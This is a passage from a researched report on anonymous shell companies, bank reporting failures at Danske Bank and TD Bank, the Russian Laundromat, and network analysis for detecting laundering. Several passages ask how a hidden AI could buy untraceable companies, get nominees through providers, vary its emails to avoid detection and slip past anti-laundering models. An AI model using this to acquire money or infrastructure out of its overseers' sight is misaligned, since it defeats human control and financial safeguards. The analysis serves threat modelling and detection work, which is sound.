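| Mentions penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Fewer providers answered the corruption client, but those that did were no stricter. About 19% of them asked for no identification, compared with 16% of those that answered the low-risk client. The terrorism client found it harder to get an anonymous company, mainly because fewer providers replied.

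Requests for certified identification fell when the client offered to pay extra, as Findley and colleagues stress. But offers to sell a company without any identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, so the extra money did not make a completely undocumented company easier to buy.

Telling providers about international law had no significant effect overall, but Allred and colleagues found that responses differed between countries. Providers in OECD countries barely reacted, while those in tax havens changed their behavior, though not always by asking for better documents. When the email mentioned penalties, the share of tax-haven providers that asked for certified identification fell from 40% to 24%, and more of them stopped replying. When it appealed to the client's and provider's wish to do the right thing, refusals rose from 6% to 14%.

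American providers responded more to mention of their own tax authority. When the client claimed that the IRS enforced the ownership rules, offers that required no identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Sharman (2014) acknowledges in *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the experiment, that the claim was false.

A firm might not reply because it is cautious, has a full inbox or doesn't want foreign clients. Allred and colleagues therefore sent a harmless question to the firms that had never replied, asking whether they were still in business and taking international customers. Fewer than 5% answered, so most would probably have ignored anyone. But the terrorism client got noticeably fewer replies than the low-risk one, which suggests that some providers screen clients by ignoring them.

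An AI would have no reason to pose as any of the suspicious clients. It could write as a consultant from Norway, and even a provider that judged risk perfectly from the email would find nothing wrong.

### The repeat in 2020 and 2021

The rules had tightened considerably by the time the researchers repeated the experiment, with FATF revising its standards and many countries introducing registers of beneficial owners. The conference paper *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds, which together involved over 12,000 requests. The published percentages for the second round add up to slightly more than 100.

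| Result | 2011–12 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Refusals became more common, but so did offers that required no identification, and requests for certified documents fell by about two-fifths. The average number of approaches needed to find an untraceable company went from about 11 to 10.

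This doesn't show that providers became more careless, because the two samples differed. The researchers searched more thoroughly the second time, some firms had closed, and new ones had opened. The mix of countries alone could make a large difference, since US providers almost never ask for certified documents. The experiment measured only what providers asked for, so it could not detect any benefit from the new registers. But if ten years of reform had made providers much stricter, these figures should show some improvement, and they don't.

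Over a longer period, tighter laws seem to have had some effect. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the first round's results with a dataset of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions. In 2000, most offshore centres had weaker laws than the large economies, but by 2015 many had stricter ones, at least on paper. Jurisdictions with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant providers, although the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. The United States was the largest exception among the major centres, as its providers were far less compliant than its laws would suggest.

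The second round also produced evidence about nominees, which is relevant to an AI that needs a human name. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations, examined replies from providers between 2019 and 2021. Of the providers willing to do business, 14% offered a nominee arrangement without being asked, often to keep the real owner off the public record. An AI might therefore be able to get a nominee through the provider instead of recruiting one itself.

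### From an offer to a bank account

The researchers ended each exchange once they knew what a provider required, so they collected offers but formed no companies. The offers were probably genuine. In earlier research, Sharman had followed 45 enquiries through to the final step and formed three companies in his own name, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. Allred and colleagues report that no provider changed its requirements along the way. Providers also told the researchers in interviews that surprising a client with new demands would be bad business.

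In a companion experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed real shell companies and emailed the world's internationally connected banks to ask for accounts. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an account of an early version by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports 12 companies and 5,000 banks. Some of the companies came from secretive jurisdictions such as the British Virgin Islands, some from countries with a reputation for corruption or terrorism, and others from Australia and New Zealand for comparison. The companies claimed annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

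The banks treated risky and ordinary companies much the same. A link to terrorism made them more likely to refuse or not reply, but neither other warning signs nor the promise of more revenue had much effect on whether they would offer an account. Findley and colleagues conclude that the banks were probably following routines rather than weighing risk against profit. If so, an AI's company would be treated like any other, and its chance of getting an account would depend on how strict the bank's routines were.

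ICIJ adds that about a third of the replies asking for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. A nominee's passport might have satisfied those banks. However, a bank that encourages an enquiry may ask for much more once it receives an application, so these replies show only how banks responded to the first contact.

### Could an enquiry give an AI away?

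Findley and colleagues argue that only service providers can realistically record who owns a shell company, because police powers and company registers are limited. One provider told the researchers, "no information is taken, so none can be given." A provider that never asks for a client's identity has nothing to give investigators later.

The experiments support the idea that regulated providers can do this job, but also LoPucki's doubt that strict providers can stop a client who can go to another provider. Unless firms report the enquiries they refuse, nobody learns how many firms have already turned the same client away.

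A few providers threatened to report the researchers' emails to the police. To avoid discovery, the researchers wrote 33 versions of their email, in case firms forwarded them to one another, and waited at least three months before approaching the same provider again. Providers would find it harder to detect an AI through shared wording, because it can easily write every email differently.

The number of enquiries might be more revealing. An AI that wanted one company could expect to find a provider that asked for no identification after about a dozen emails, which nobody would notice. The earlier example of agents funding $1 million of computing power a year involved 183 companies, and buying each from a different provider of this kind would take about 2,100 emails. The AI could avoid most of these emails by buying many companies from the same provider, but that provider's client file would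 then connect them all.

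## Danske Bank in Estonia and the limits of bank reporting

Once a company has a bank account, the bank is supposed to monitor it and report anything suspicious. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of some 10,000 foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Many of these customers were shell companies with hidden owners. Supervisors raised concerns as early as 2007, but the last of the accounts did not close until early 2016.

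The fullest account is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law firm that the bank's board hired. The firm also advised Danske on other matters, so it did not call its investigation fully independent. The other main source is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2022.

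Danske took over these customers in 2007, when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank and its Estonian subsidiary. They made up 2–4% of the branch's customers, but in 2013 they brought in 99% of its profit before credit losses. The most common home countries were Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands. Many of the British customers were limited partnerships or limited liability partnerships, forms that law and accounting firms often use. According to ICIJ's *Inside scandal-rocked Danske Estonia and the shell company factories that served it*, a handful of agencies registered such partnerships in bulk, usually naming offshore shell companies as the owners. A private letter then gave control to the real owner. One agency charged less than $330.

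### Customer checks

Estonian law required customer due diligence, but the branch often ignored its own written rules for it. Representatives could open accounts from Russia without sending the documents to Estonia. Some customers were unregulated payment firms that moved money for their own clients, whose identities the branch did not know.

Some staff knew more than they wrote down. In February 2014, an employee told three of Danske's auditors that the branch did not identify owners because doing so could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information.

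Some bankers sold shell companies to their customers. ICIJ found from leaked police files that staff secretly ran Beta Consult, a Marshall Islands company that helped set up British partnerships for the branch's clients. The last digit of each invoice number was part of a code that showed which banker had made the sale. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle judged 42 employees and agents suspicious, and Danske reported eight former employees to the police, but the firm could not establish how much criminal collusion there had been. Danske admitted in its guilty plea that employees had conspired with customers to disguise the nature of their transactions. Customer checks depend on the people who carry them out, and some of those people at this branch profited from the customers they were supposed to check.

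### Transaction monitoring

The branch had its own computer system, so Danske's headquarters could not monitor its payments directly. In 2008 the bank's executive board cancelled a plan to move the branch onto the group's system because it would "simply be too expensive". The branch had no automated monitoring for suspicious transactions. Account managers reviewed payments by hand, and auditors later found that each had too many customers to do this effectively. Staff were supposed to review certain payments above €500,000, but Estonia's financial supervisor found these reviews entirely perfunctory. Most of the reviewers were the customers' own account managers.

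The data was good enough for investigators to identify many suspicious customers. From 2017, they loaded 87 million payments into one software platform, along with customer records and outside data. They scored the customers against a list of risk indicators and examined those with the most hits first. By September 2018, they had found about 6,200 suspicious customers and put each in the category that fitted best.

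| Main reason for suspicion | Customers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Shared an address, email, phone number or other detail with suspicious customers | 3,500 |
| Payments did not match the revenue in public accounts | 1,700 |
| Public reports linked them to laundering schemes | 500 |
| Other suspicious features or behaviour | 450 |
| Dealt with suspicious customers of other banks | 50 |

More than four-fifths of these customers fall into the first two categories, neither of which required evidence of a crime. In one group, 53 Danish partnerships shared seven Copenhagen addresses and mostly the same directors. These results come from the riskiest customers, so the proportions may not hold for the roughly 8,800 that investigators had not yet examined. The results still show that a bank can find suspicious groups by comparing customers with one another. The branch's managers could hardly find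 such groups by reviewing one payment at a time.

### Suspicious activity reports

The branch filed suspicious activity reports on only 653 of the roughly 10,000 customers in the portfolio. It therefore reported at most about one in ten of the customers that investigators later found suspicious. Estonia's financial intelligence unit asked the branch about 1,007 of the portfolio's customers, more than the branch had reported. The Estonian supervisor also found that the branch asked some clients to close their accounts when it should have closed the accounts itself and reported the clients.

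The number of reports reassured Danske's management. At a meeting in March 2010, its executive board discussed the branch's 30% share of all such reports in Estonia. One explanation given was that Danske had higher standards than other Estonian banks. But only about 13% of the branch's reports from 2007 to 2015 concerned the non-resident portfolio, which accounted for about 40% of the value of its payments. A bank that files many reports can therefore look vigilant even while it ignores its riskiest customers.

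A more diligent bank would still have had limited information. Bruun & Hjejle point out that a bank in the middle of a chain of payments may see only who paid its customer and whom its customer paid. If Alder pays Birch and Birch pays Cedar, Birch's bank may not know where Alder got the money or what Cedar does with it. Even a bank that follows every rule can rarely tell whether money came from a crime. It can only report a suspicion, and the intelligence unit must then collect evidence from other banks and other countries.

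Banks in New York did report some of the same partnerships. ICIJ examined more than 2,100 leaked reports to FinCEN and found 3,267 British partnerships named in the reports and their attachments. Many of the partnerships had accounts at Danske's branch or other Baltic banks, and four agencies had created more than half of the 3,267. The reports were confidential, so an analyst at one bank would not have known what another bank had reported.

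### The banks that handled the dollars

To send and receive US dollars, the branch needed correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and process their payments. It used three in New York, identified in the court papers as U.S. Bank 1, 2 and 3. The three banks processed about $160 billion for the portfolio between 2007 and 2016.

When staff from U.S. Bank 1 visited Estonia in September 2008, branch employees told them that if the US bank questioned a client's payments, the branch would advise the client to split its business between two or three companies. This helped the client avoid the US bank's monitoring. U.S. Bank 1 asked the branch to stop. In a call that November, Danske's compliance executives said there had been a misunderstanding and promised automated monitoring by the end of 2009, but the branch never got it.

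In December 2011, U.S. Bank 1 asked Danske Bank's Estonian branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with firms under US sanctions. It also asked whether the branch had any information on affiliated companies. The account manager answered "no", although the company's owner had three other accounts at the branch. Two months later, U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending it the company's payments. The manager replied that the company no longer had an account, which was true, but the owner was still using the other three. An employee of U.S. Bank 1 later changed the bank's procedures so that a bank dropping a suspicious company had to confirm in writing that it had dropped the owner too.

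U.S. Bank 1 ended its relationship with the branch in 2013, but it wanted to keep its business with Danske, so it let the branch leave voluntarily. Danske then opened an account for the branch at U.S. Bank 3 without disclosing why the branch needed one. On a form that asked about high-risk customers, the branch's head of anti-money laundering answered that the branch had none. In May 2015, U.S. Bank 3 asked Danske not to send it any payments for shell companies. Danske did nothing for three months, then sent U.S. Bank 3 more of these payments because U.S. Bank 2 was also withdrawing.

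These false answers became the basis of the US case. Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. Prosecutors did not charge it under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering by banks. Money Laundering Watch's *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing, High-Risk Customers* (2023) suggests this was because the act might not have applied to Danske's activities in Estonia. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Danske had lied to other banks, but did not have to trace each customer's money back to a crime.

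### Supervisors in two countries

The first official warnings came within months of Danske's purchase. In June 2007, Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor that clients of the Estonian bank were taking part in doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly". It suspected tax evasion or money laundering. The Danish supervisor forwarded the letter to Danske. That August, the Estonian supervisor criticised the bank for underestimating the risks of its offshore customers. Danske told the Danish supervisor that the Estonian inspection had produced no "material observations".

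The Estonian supervisor told its Danish counterpart about its findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014, according to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*. When the Danish supervisor asked Danske for an explanation in 2012 and 2013, headquarters passed on the branch managers' account without checking it. Both supervisors therefore depended on information from the branch managers they were asking about.

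The Estonian inspection of 2014 was much tougher. A Danske compliance employee called the summary of the draft report "brutal to say the least". The branch accepted one of the report's observations, partly accepted six and rejected 28. The Estonian supervisor ordered changes in July 2015, and the Danish supervisor reprimanded Danske's board in March 2016, after the portfolio had closed.

### The dormant accounts of Lantana Trade

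Howard Wilkinson, a British employee who ran Danske's Baltic trading unit from 2007 to 2014, found evidence of the problem almost by accident. In the summer of 2012, a colleague at the branch needed financial information about a client, a British limited liability partnership. Wilkinson paid £1 to download its accounts from Companies House, the British company register, according to Fraud Conference News' *'Accidental Whistleblower' Decries Corporate Irresponsibility*. The accounts described the partnership as dormant, with no trading or assets, but Danske's records showed an active customer. Wilkinson reported the discrepancy within the branch.

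OCCRP's *Russia Laundered Millions via Danske Bank Estonia* names the partnership as Lantana Trade LLP, dates the false filing to 2013, and reports that huge sums had passed through its bank account. Wilkinson later wrote that a bank employee had helped the company "fix the 'error'" by filing new accounts, and that these were false too.

On 27 December 2013, Wilkinson emailed a member of Danske's executive board and three departments under the heading "knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". In January, he reported three more customers with similar irregularities. According to ICIJ, the head of the branch told his staff in 2014 that the whistleblower wanted the accounts of nine British partnerships closed within 48 hours.

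Danske's auditors confirmed much of this after only a few days at the branch. One described the results as a "fire raging". In April 2014 an outside firm listed 17 serious weaknesses in the branch's controls. But Danske's managers cancelled an independent investigation, partly because two executives feared more "drama". A company lawyer in London initially thought that Danske should share Wilkinson's allegations with the British police or other law enforcement, but the head of compliance told colleagues that the lawyer had said the opposite.

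Danske chose to close the portfolio gradually. Its chief executive warned that leaving too quickly could reduce the sale price of the Baltic business. These customers moved about $40 billion more through US banks between 2014 and 2016. Danske did not tell any authority about Wilkinson's allegations until the Danish supervisor asked for information at the end of 2017.

The case had several triggers. Wilkinson compared a public filing with bank records, which led to the internal audit. Pressure from the Estonian supervisor and the loss of a US correspondent bank led Danske to close the accounts. In 2017, journalists brought public scrutiny by using leaked payment data to report on two laundering schemes that had passed through the branch. Danske ordered its full investigation of the customers only after those stories appeared.

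Wilkinson's check took little effort and did not require knowing where the money came from, but someone had to think of doing it and managers had to be willing to act on the result. Nobody at the branch had made it routine, yet a mismatch between public accounts and payments was later the main reason for suspecting about 1,700 customers.

### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

Automated monitoring might not have solved Danske's problem. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had an automated system but didn't use it to monitor most of its payments. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

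From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not automatically monitor domestic electronic transfers between accounts, most cheques and several other kinds of payment. Westfair Online reports that these made up 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* blames this on senior executives, who put keeping spending level, under a "flat cost paradigm", ahead of updating the controls.

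Laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, according to Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties*. One network moved over $470 million of this through accounts in nominees' names and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Some TD staff, like some at Danske, helped customers they should have reported.

The $670 million is less than one dollar for every $25,000 that went unmonitored. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and investigators probably did not find all the laundering, but it shows how rare suspicious payments can be. A system that monitored everything would have to find them without producing more false alarms than its analysts could review.

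### What happens to the reports

Banks and other firms in the United States filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. Britain received about 860,000 in the year to March 2023. Countries' totals are hard to compare because some, such as the Netherlands, also require reports on payments above a set amount.

Few reports seem to lead to further investigation. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of reports, a share that had not changed since 2006. EU countries received almost a million reports in 2014, about two-thirds of them in Britain and the Netherlands. In the United States, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that a median of 4% of banks' reports led to an enquiry from law enforcement. The true rate of use is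 probably higher, because banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful and investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

Authorities recover very little criminal money. In *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), Europol estimated that EU countries froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1%. In 2023 it still estimated that less than 2% was confiscated. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1% of laundered money, probably about 0.2%.

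These percentages are much less certain than they look, because authorities can count what they confiscate but can only estimate what criminals earn. Europol's 1.1% comes from dividing about €1.2 billion in confiscations by an estimated €110 billion in proceeds. If the real proceeds were half as large, the rate would be twice as high. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that there was too little good data to evaluate the system properly. Recovery rates also leave out any crime that the controls deter. Even so, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for authorities to be recovering a large share.

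A bank's report can still start a successful investigation. In 2007, North Fork Bank in New York reported unusual transfers by Eliot Spitzer, the state's governor, before it knew of any crime. Investigators first suspected corruption, but they followed the money to QAT Consulting Group, a shell company that collected payments for a prostitution business called Emperors Club VIP. Four people who ran the business pleaded guilty. Spitzer resigned in March 2008, though prosecutors did not charge him.

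## The Russian Laundromat and network analysis

Danske Bank was one of many banks that received money from the Russian Laundromat, a scheme that moved about $20 billion out of Russia between 2010 and 2014 by pretending to repay loans that nobody had made. Journalists later reconstructed much of it with network analysis, which maps companies, people and payments as linked points to find groups under common control. They could do this because someone leaked them the bank records. Software that looks for such networks without a leak has much less data to analyze.

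### Fictitious loans and genuine court orders

*The Russian Laundromat* (2014) was the first exposé of the scheme by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. It describes a typical transaction. Two shell companies, often British and with hidden owners, signed a contract for one to lend the other between $100 million and $800 million, but no money changed hands. Russian companies guaranteed the debt, usually with a Moldovan citizen involved so that Moldovan courts could hear the case. The borrower then refused to pay, the lender sued the guarantors, and a Moldovan judge ordered them to pay.

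The Russian companies wanted to lose because the order gave them a legal reason to send money abroad. They paid the fake debt into a court bailiff's account at Moldindconbank, a Moldovan bank. Most of the money then went to the lender's account at Trasta Komercbanka in Latvia. Latvia is in the European Union, so banks elsewhere were less likely to question payments from there.

More than 20 judges in 15 courts issued over 50 of these orders. The debts totaled about $20 billion, more than twice Moldova's 2013 GDP of just under $8.5 billion. Nearly $17 billion went through one bailiff's account. The courts ruled within five days because neither side contested the debts, according to *The Russian Laundromat* (Tofilat and Negruta, 2019), a report by two Moldovan anti-corruption campaigners.

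Some of the Moldovans seem to have known very little. OCCRP found one guarantor working at Chișinău airport. He had been looking for a first job when a man he met in a restaurant offered to make him manager of a consultancy's new branch. He collected packages of documents from the bus station, sent them on to Russia, and signed a paper stating that he had no objection to a court case. He earned $100 in four months, and the branch never opened.

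### Early warnings in Moldova

The court orders themselves drew scrutiny. In February 2012 the newspaper Adevărul reported that a Moldovan woman had taken on a debt of $300 million. Tofilat and Negruta found that prosecutors opened an investigation soon afterwards, and that Moldova's security council told prosecutors in mid-2012 to look into information from the central bank. That December, the council that oversees judges found multiple violations in a $30 million ruling, but the scheme continued until 2014.

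Moldovan law gave the authorities some excuse, because Moldindconbank could not refuse a payment that a court had ordered. But the German Marshall Fund's *Massive Russian Financial Flows Through Moldova Show Small Jurisdictions Matter* points out that nothing forced the bank to keep accepting customers with nearly identical and dubious paperwork. It is unclear how much the bank reported. A former central bank governor said the bank had reported every such transaction, but the financial intelligence unit fined it about $250,000 for failing to report.

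A more serious obstacle was that Moldovan prosecutors could open a money laundering case only if they could prove that the money came from a crime, which in practice required a ruling from a Russian court. Russia sent two investigators to Chișinău in September 2014. According to OCCRP's *The Russian Laundromat Exposed* (2017), their passports had consecutive numbers and were one day old, and the Moldovans learned nothing useful from the investigators. A rule like Moldova's would prevent a laundering case if an AI had earned its money lawfully.

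The scheme was also large enough to affect national statistics. Tofilat and Negruta show that payments into Moldovan banks from former Soviet countries rose from $6.5 billion in 2010 to $32.1 billion in 2013, then fell to $3.2 billion in 2015. Exports to those countries and remittances from them came to only about $2 billion a year. Tofilat and Negruta estimate that $71 billion of the inflow was suspicious. The central bank attributed it to deposits, loans and derivatives between banks, so the total is disputed. Still, anyone who compared the payments with exports and remittances would have had reason to ask questions, even without customers' names. An AI's companies would have to be enormous, or based in a very small economy, to be visible in national statistics.

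### The leaked bank records

For the 2014 exposé, reporters had law enforcement reports and some of Trasta's banking records, which OCCRP's *Latvian Bank Was Laundering Tool* (2014) describes, but they didn't know who was paying money in or who was getting it out. An anonymous source then gave OCCRP and the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta a much larger set of records from both banks, and OCCRP's *About the Project* (2017) explains how they used it.

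Data analysts first wrote 1,500 lines of code to turn the files, some of them PDFs, into one database of 75,000 transfers. They compared the company names with international sanctions lists, which produced several stories. Reporters from 32 countries then looked up the companies in national registers. Many of the directors and shareholders were dummies, but the reporters recognised some from earlier investigations. Reporters often knew names that their colleagues in other countries did not, though some searches still found nothing useful.

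Only 21 companies, registered in Britain, Cyprus and New Zealand, were at the centre of the Laundromat. OCCRP counted 26,746 payments from them to 96 countries between 2011 and 2014, an average of almost 1,300 per company. Companies with that many payments stand out once all the payments are mapped together.

Individual payments were harder to follow. OCCRP's *Dirty Money Laundered to Reinvest in Moldovan Banks* describes a chain from March 2013 in which a bailiff sent $967,000 to a company, Westburn. The next day, Westburn sent $974,000 to Denison, which sent $988,000 to Caldon. Each payment was slightly larger than the last, so the accounts must have held other money. A program searching for identical amounts would miss this chain, but one searching for accounts that passed on roughly what they had just received would probably find it.

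A link to one of the core companies did not prove guilt. Samsung and Ericsson received Laundromat money because users of the scheme bought real goods with it. Spending on cars, furs and school fees also helped reporters identify the people who had benefited. An AI's purchases would reveal less, because it would have less use for personal goods and its spending on servers would look like any software firm's.

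The reporters also searched the Panama Papers, files leaked from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. ICIJ and its partners had published stories about the files in 2016, and ICIJ had put the companies, owners, intermediaries and addresses from them into a graph database, which stores records and the links between them. A reporter could start from one name and follow its links without knowing in advance which document contained the next name. The database helped OCCRP identify some of the hidden owners, and some of the core companies turned up in a Mossack Fonseca email exchange.

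### Convictions without punishment

By March 2017, Moldovan prosecutors had charged 16 judges and four bailiffs. The cases took so long that guilty judges escaped punishment. Moldpres' *Supreme Court of Justice delivered first verdict in Russian Laundromat cases* reports that the court found a former judge had knowingly issued an unlawful order for $200 million in 2011, but the five-year time limit on punishing him had expired. An appeal court reached the same result in December 2025 for a judge who had issued orders for $180 million and $610 million, according to Moldpres' *Another former magistrate of Moldova found guilty in 'Laundromat' scheme avoids punishment*. Courts have acquitted some of the others.

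Trasta lost its licence in March 2016, more than a year after the exposé. OCCRP's *European Regulators Failed to Spot Suspicious Money Flooding Through Latvia’s Banks* found that FinCEN received reports of over $200 million in suspicious transactions from the bank in the six months before it lost its licence.

The best-known defendant is Veaceslav Platon, a former member of parliament who owned shares in Moldindconbank. A Moscow court sentenced him in his absence to 24 years in prison (Radio Moldova, *Veaceslav Platon sentenced to 24 years in prison by a Moscow court*, 2025). Moldova wants Britain to extradite him. He denies wrongdoing and told a London court in July 2026 that the prosecution was political (Reuters, *Moldovan businessman Platon fights extradition from UK, alleges political prosecution*, 2026). The hearing was due to resume in November, with a ruling to follow.

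### Six invented companies

A small invented example shows how network analysis works and how it goes wrong. An analyst has these entries from a company register:

| Company | Address | Director | Director born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | 12 Mill Lane | Anna Petrova | March 1981 |
| Heron | 12 Mill Lane | Ana Petrova | March 1981 |
| Kestrel | 8 Dock Road | Tom Reid | June 1974 |
| Lapwing | 3 Quay Street | Tom Reid | June 1974 |
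| Plover | 12 Mill Lane | Jane Cole | May 1990 |
| Wren | 12 Mill Lane | Anna Petrova | October 1962 |

The analyst also has bank records. Finch pays Heron $40,000. Over the next three days, Heron pays Kestrel $39,600, Kestrel pays Lapwing $39,200, and Lapwing pays Finch $38,800. Plover and Wren exchange no payments with the others.

First the analyst draws a point for each company, person and address, and a line wherever the records connect two of them. Companies that share a director or an address are two steps apart. The analyst draws each payment as an arrow labeled with its amount and date.

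Next the analyst has to decide which names belong to the same person. Is Finch's Anna Petrova the same woman as Heron's Ana Petrova? The usual method starts with the odds that two random entries belong to one person, say one to a million. It then multiplies them by how much more often each detail agrees for one person than for two different people. Suppose two entries for the same person have matching or nearly matching names 95% of the time, against 1 time in 50,000 for different people. For the month and year of birth, suppose the figures are 98% and 1 in 600. The odds become

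$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{0.95}{1/50{,}000} \times \frac{0.98}{1/600} \approx 28$$

or 28 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 97%. The name alone would have given less than 5%. Wren's director has exactly the same name as Finch's, but their birth dates differ, which cuts the probability that they are one woman to about 0.1%. The rarity of the name matters a lot too. If 1 pair in 2,000 matched instead of 1 in 50,000, the probability for Finch and Heron would be only about 53%. The calculation also assumes that the details are independent and the birth dates genuine, and a false identity document would defeat the second assumption.

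The address causes a different problem. Suppose 12 Mill Lane belongs to a company service provider and 3,000 companies use it. That creates almost 4.5 million pairs of companies with a shared address, nearly all of them otherwise unconnected. An analyst who grouped companies by address would put Finch and Heron with Plover and Wren, and would miss Kestrel and Lapwing.

One remedy is to give a link less weight the more companies share the detail behind it. If n companies share a detail, each link through it might count for 1/(n − 1). A link through Mill Lane then counts for about 0.0003, while a link through Mr Reid, who directs only two companies, counts for 1. The same rule would give little weight to links through a professional nominee who directs thousands of companies.

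With the weak links removed, Finch and Heron form one pair and Kestrel and Lapwing another. The payments join the two pairs into a ring, and Plover and Wren drop out. The analyst now has a reason to ask why the money went in a circle, but no proof of wrongdoing, because a parent company and its subsidiaries might also pay one another. The register could not have revealed the ring, and neither could any single bank if each company used a different one.

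Moldova's central bank did something similar with real shareholders in 2015 and 2016, when it concluded that the apparently separate owners of 43.11% of Moldova-Agroindbank were acting together. Timpul.md's *Platon, învinuit într-o schemă de 400 de milioane de lei* (2026) lists some of the evidence, including money from the same sources, the route the dividends took, shared IP addresses, and shareholders and their representatives who crossed the border together. Prosecutors accuse Platon of organising the purchase, partly with Laundromat money, and sent the case to court in September 2026. An AI's nominees might not know of one another, so they would have no reason to travel together. Shared internet connections and sources of money would be more promising clues.

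### Precision, recall and rare events

Two measures show how well software finds laundering. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are laundering, and recall is the share of all the laundering that the software flags. In the example, grouping by address picked out four companies, of which two belonged to the ring, so its precision was 50%. It found two of the ring's four members, so its recall was also 50%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

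$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Much of the recent research uses graph neural networks, programs that learn to classify each point in a network partly from its neighbours. An early test used the Elliptic dataset of real bitcoin transactions, some of them labelled lawful or illicit. According to *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026), Weber and colleagues were among the first to apply a graph neural network to this dataset. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so researchers can see payments between all its users, which nobody can do for bank customers.

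*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) explains that public data from real banks is scarce because transactions are confidential and the law restricts disclosing which suspicions were confirmed. Researchers studying banks therefore rely heavily on artificial data. IBM's AML-World generator, for example, simulates large numbers of transactions that include several laundering patterns.

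*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports that earlier models reached F1 scores as high as 0.760 on simulated bank transactions from the IT-AML generator. That score could mean 76% precision and 76% recall, or 95% precision and 63% recall. A bank short of analysts would much prefer the higher precision, while an investigator who wanted to find every company in a group might prefer the higher recall.

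Results like this can collapse when laundering is rarer than it was in the test. Suppose a program finds 76% of laundering payments and wrongly flags 240 innocent ones in every million:

| Laundering payments per million | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 76% |
| 100 | 76 | 240 | 24% |
| 10 | 8 | 240 | 3% |

The program is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one an analyst would have to check about 30 alerts to find one real case. Companies secretly run by an AI would presumably be even rarer.

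Artificial data is also tidier than real data. The people who write a generator decide what laundering looks like, such as a ring of payments or one account that pays many others, and a program can score well by learning those patterns, though real launderers may use different ones. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) cautions that its simulated results are not expected to reflect patterns in particular countries. Simulated transactions are also labelled perfectly, whereas undetected laundering is labelled innocent in a bank's records. A program trained on those records could learn to ignore the schemes that succeeded.

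Nobody has confirmed a case of a hidden AI-run company, so there would be no labeled examples to learn from. Programs that learn from known cases would have to rely on these companies resembling human laundering. Methods that need no labels seem a better fit. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* cites one that scores accounts for "smurfing", or splitting money into many small payments, and that matched or outperformed trained models on precision and recall. An AI with lawful income might not need to split payments, but a similar method could look for companies that quietly fund one another.

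### Tests on real payments

A few tests have used real bank data. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* mentions strong results at the Norwegian bank DNB from a method that treats people, companies and transactions as different kinds of points in a network. Those results are AUC scores, which measure how reliably a program ranks guilty items above innocent ones. A program with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when guilty items are very rare.

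DNB is only one bank, whereas the Laundromat used dozens. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio and Fenoglio, 2026) notes that most graph methods assume a pooled record of every account and payment, which does not exist. Federated learning is a partial substitute, in which each bank trains a model on its own customers' data and shares what the model has learned instead of the records.

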